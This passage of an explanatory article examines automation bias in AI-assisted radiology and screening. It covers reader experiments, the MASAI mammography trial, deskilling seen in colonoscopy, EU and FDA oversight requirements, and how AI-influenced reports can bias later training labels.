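| Result saved, region outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led the radiologists to make more errors in every session that used AI. They raised slightly fewer false alarms when they believed the result would not be saved. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded result feels legally safer. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study similarly said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI mark even if they doubted it.

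The outline reduced the number of missed cancers, which is surprising because the X-rays on which the AI missed a cancer had no outline. The researchers suggest that outlines on other images saved readers effort, leaving them more attention for the rest. But the session with outlines always came last, so the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, and practice may explain part of the gain. Practice can't explain why errors rose after the first session, since it should have reduced them.

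The estimates are imprecise because the analysis included five radiologists, after the researchers excluded a sixth who had seen through the cover story, and only four X-rays had a wrong "normal" result. That gives 20 readings per session, and the difference in missed cancers between saving and not saving the result wasn't significant. On the 78 X-rays with a correct AI result, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it.

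In comments published by RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Bernstein and colleagues' results suggest that accountability has to be designed carefully, because a record of disagreement with the software may push a radiologist towards its answer. Training alone may be insufficient. In a trial that Sánchez cites, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial used written cases and had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course had helped.

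### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians can also give the software too little weight. The public Collab-CXR dataset contains 227 radiologists' assessments of chest X-rays, made with and without an AI model's predictions and with and without the patient's history. In an earlier analysis from the same project, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied 180 radiologists. The model alone was more accurate than about two-thirds of them. Showing them its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the patient's history did.

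The analysis found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the evidence. They gave the model's prediction too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. Suppose a disease is present in half of the patients, and for one patient the radiologist's estimate of its probability is 70% and the model's is 80%. If the two estimates were independent, the odds would multiply (7/3 × 4 = 28/3), making the disease 90% likely. If both were based on the same pale patch, the second estimate would add little, and the answer should stay closer to 80%. A radiologist who mostly kept to their own view might answer 72%.

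These results are compatible with automation bias, since a reader can follow some wrong suggestions and reject some right ones. The very experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study did both. They gave the wrong category for about 18% of the mammograms that the software had categorized correctly.

In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that automation bias is partly a general tendency to take advice when unsure, which a second human reader could also trigger.

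### Randomised screening trials

Screening trials measure how many cancers a programme finds when radiologists use AI software on real patients, so the result already includes any harm from wrong suggestions. The largest randomised trial, MASAI, assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software highlighted suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. About 90% of these mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

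The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after screening found nothing, either between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one.

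| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is much stronger evidence about screening than the reader experiments provide, because it comes from a real product used in a population with an ordinary rate of cancer, for decisions that affected patients.

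The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of the interval is an increase of 18%. They can therefore conclude that AI-supported reading isn't much worse on this measure, but the trial wasn't large enough to show that it is better, as Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

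The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, for totals of about 420 and 355. Random allocation should give both groups a similar number of women with cancer. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have appeared in the other group after the two years, and finding those early may help. Others may never have caused symptoms, and some may be due to chance. Any of these would raise the measured sensitivity. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning still confined to where they started. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

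The MASAI trial doesn't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, because it had no group without a radiologist. It tested triage and on-screen marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Evidence from other programmes supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was similar. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading work fell by 33.5%. Neither study randomised the women, so other differences between the groups or periods may have contributed.

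The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the only randomised evidence of higher detection comes from one country and one AI system, and concludes that programmes should test a product locally before relying on it. A British trial called EDITH is due to begin recruiting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*.

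The local setting matters partly because radiologists shift their decisions towards the software's threshold. When radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study used AI to reread a list in which half the women had cancer, their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. An earlier study had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of the average radiologist in ordinary screening. Cancer is rare in screening, so the threshold was too strict for this list. A hospital that applies a screening threshold to patients with symptoms could have the same problem.

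### Detection without the software

Clinicians need skills that don't depend on the software to correct it. During colonoscopy, software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, on the live video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Colonoscopy has also provided the first direct evidence that clinicians' independent skills may decline.

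In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI after it had become part of routine practice. The study covered 1,443 unaided colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

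One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to notice adenomas. But the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so the patients may have differed, or something else at the centres may have changed. It also covered only three months of AI use, so it can't show whether the effect grows, fades or disappears once doctors are used to switching between working with and without AI.

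Even if the whole decline was real, the software might still do more good than harm. If a centre gained 14.4 percentage points on colonoscopies with AI, as in the randomised trial, and lost 6.0 points on the others, it would find more adenomas overall by using AI for more than about 30% of its procedures. With the smaller gain of 8.8 points from another trial, the threshold would be about 40%. These are rough estimates because the studies took place in different hospitals with different starting rates. Even if the centre found more adenomas overall, patients whose doctor had no software that day would be worse off.

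The research Sánchez reviewed includes no comparable study of radiologists. A hospital could look for a decline by having its radiologists read a small random sample of scans without AI each month and comparing their readings with later biopsies or follow-up.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor, which covers most software that interprets scans. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to manage how they annotate, label and clean training and test data. The data must be relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article doesn't set how many experts must label an image or how well they must agree.

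Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't oblige a hospital to have two radiologists read a scan.

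The Act as adopted applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, makers of imaging software did not yet have to meet the requirements in December 2026.

The FDA has no general rule that a clinician must check every output, and it has authorised autonomous software for diabetic retinopathy. For software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose lesions, its regulations require manufacturers to show that readers perform better with the device than without it. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did not include this comparison. In its 2021 principles for machine learning, written with the Canadian and British regulators, the FDA also asks developers to consider how well the person and the software perform as a team. In draft guidance from January 2025,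 it asks manufacturers who use clinicians' opinions as the reference standard to explain how they collected and combined those opinions and how much the clinicians varied.

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were all free to reject the model's suggestions, but when a suggestion was wrong, most ratings in every group were wrong too. Hospitals are most likely to buy such software when their radiologists are tired or there are too few of them to supervise it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, warns that automation bias may also be worse under those conditions.

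Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a model's wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. In September 2026, the ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that the body handling negligence claims for the health service in England had received its first claims in which AI use was a possible factor. Fear of liability could lead to unnecessary tests, such as follow-up scans of areas that the model marked but the radiologist doesn't think are abnormal.

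### AI-assisted reports as training labels

Training labels can be extracted from radiologists' signed reports, as they were for the large public chest X-ray collections. If the radiologist had seen a model's suggestion, the label partly reflects the model's output. The report may look just like one written without help, in which case the software or language model that extracts the label cannot distinguish the two.

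As an illustration, a program might mark 850 of 1,000 X-rays that show a lung nodule and miss the other 150. If radiologists accepted all the correct marks and responded to the missed nodules as Bernstein and colleagues' readers did to a wrong "normal", they would overlook 33% of the 150, or about 50 nodules. Without the program, they would overlook about 3%, or four or five.

The reports would then describe 950 of the X-rays as showing a nodule and 50 as clear. All 50 wrong labels would be for the kind of nodule the program misses, so a new model trained on the reports would learn from apparently expert labels that many such nodules are normal. If the hospital also tested the old program against the reports, the program's sensitivity would appear to be 89% (850 of 950) instead of the true 85%.

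False alarms can enter the labels in the same way. If trainees accept a program's false aneurysm marks, the next model trained on their reports may mark the same harmless loops in blood vessels. Software may influence the labels more when it drafts the report, because the radiologist then has to notice a missing sentence as well as a missing mark. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers to examine their data for possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

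Hospitals can limit the problem by recording what the software showed, which version it was, and whether the radiologist gave an opinion before seeing its output. Developers could then leave AI-assisted reports out of test sets, or give them less weight in training. For breast screening, cancer registries offer another check that doesn't depend on the original report. If a woman develops cancer within two years of a mammogram that the radiologist and the software both called normal, an expert can review the image. Some of these cancers weren't visible at the time, but mammograms where the cancer was visible should be among the first to have their labels corrected.
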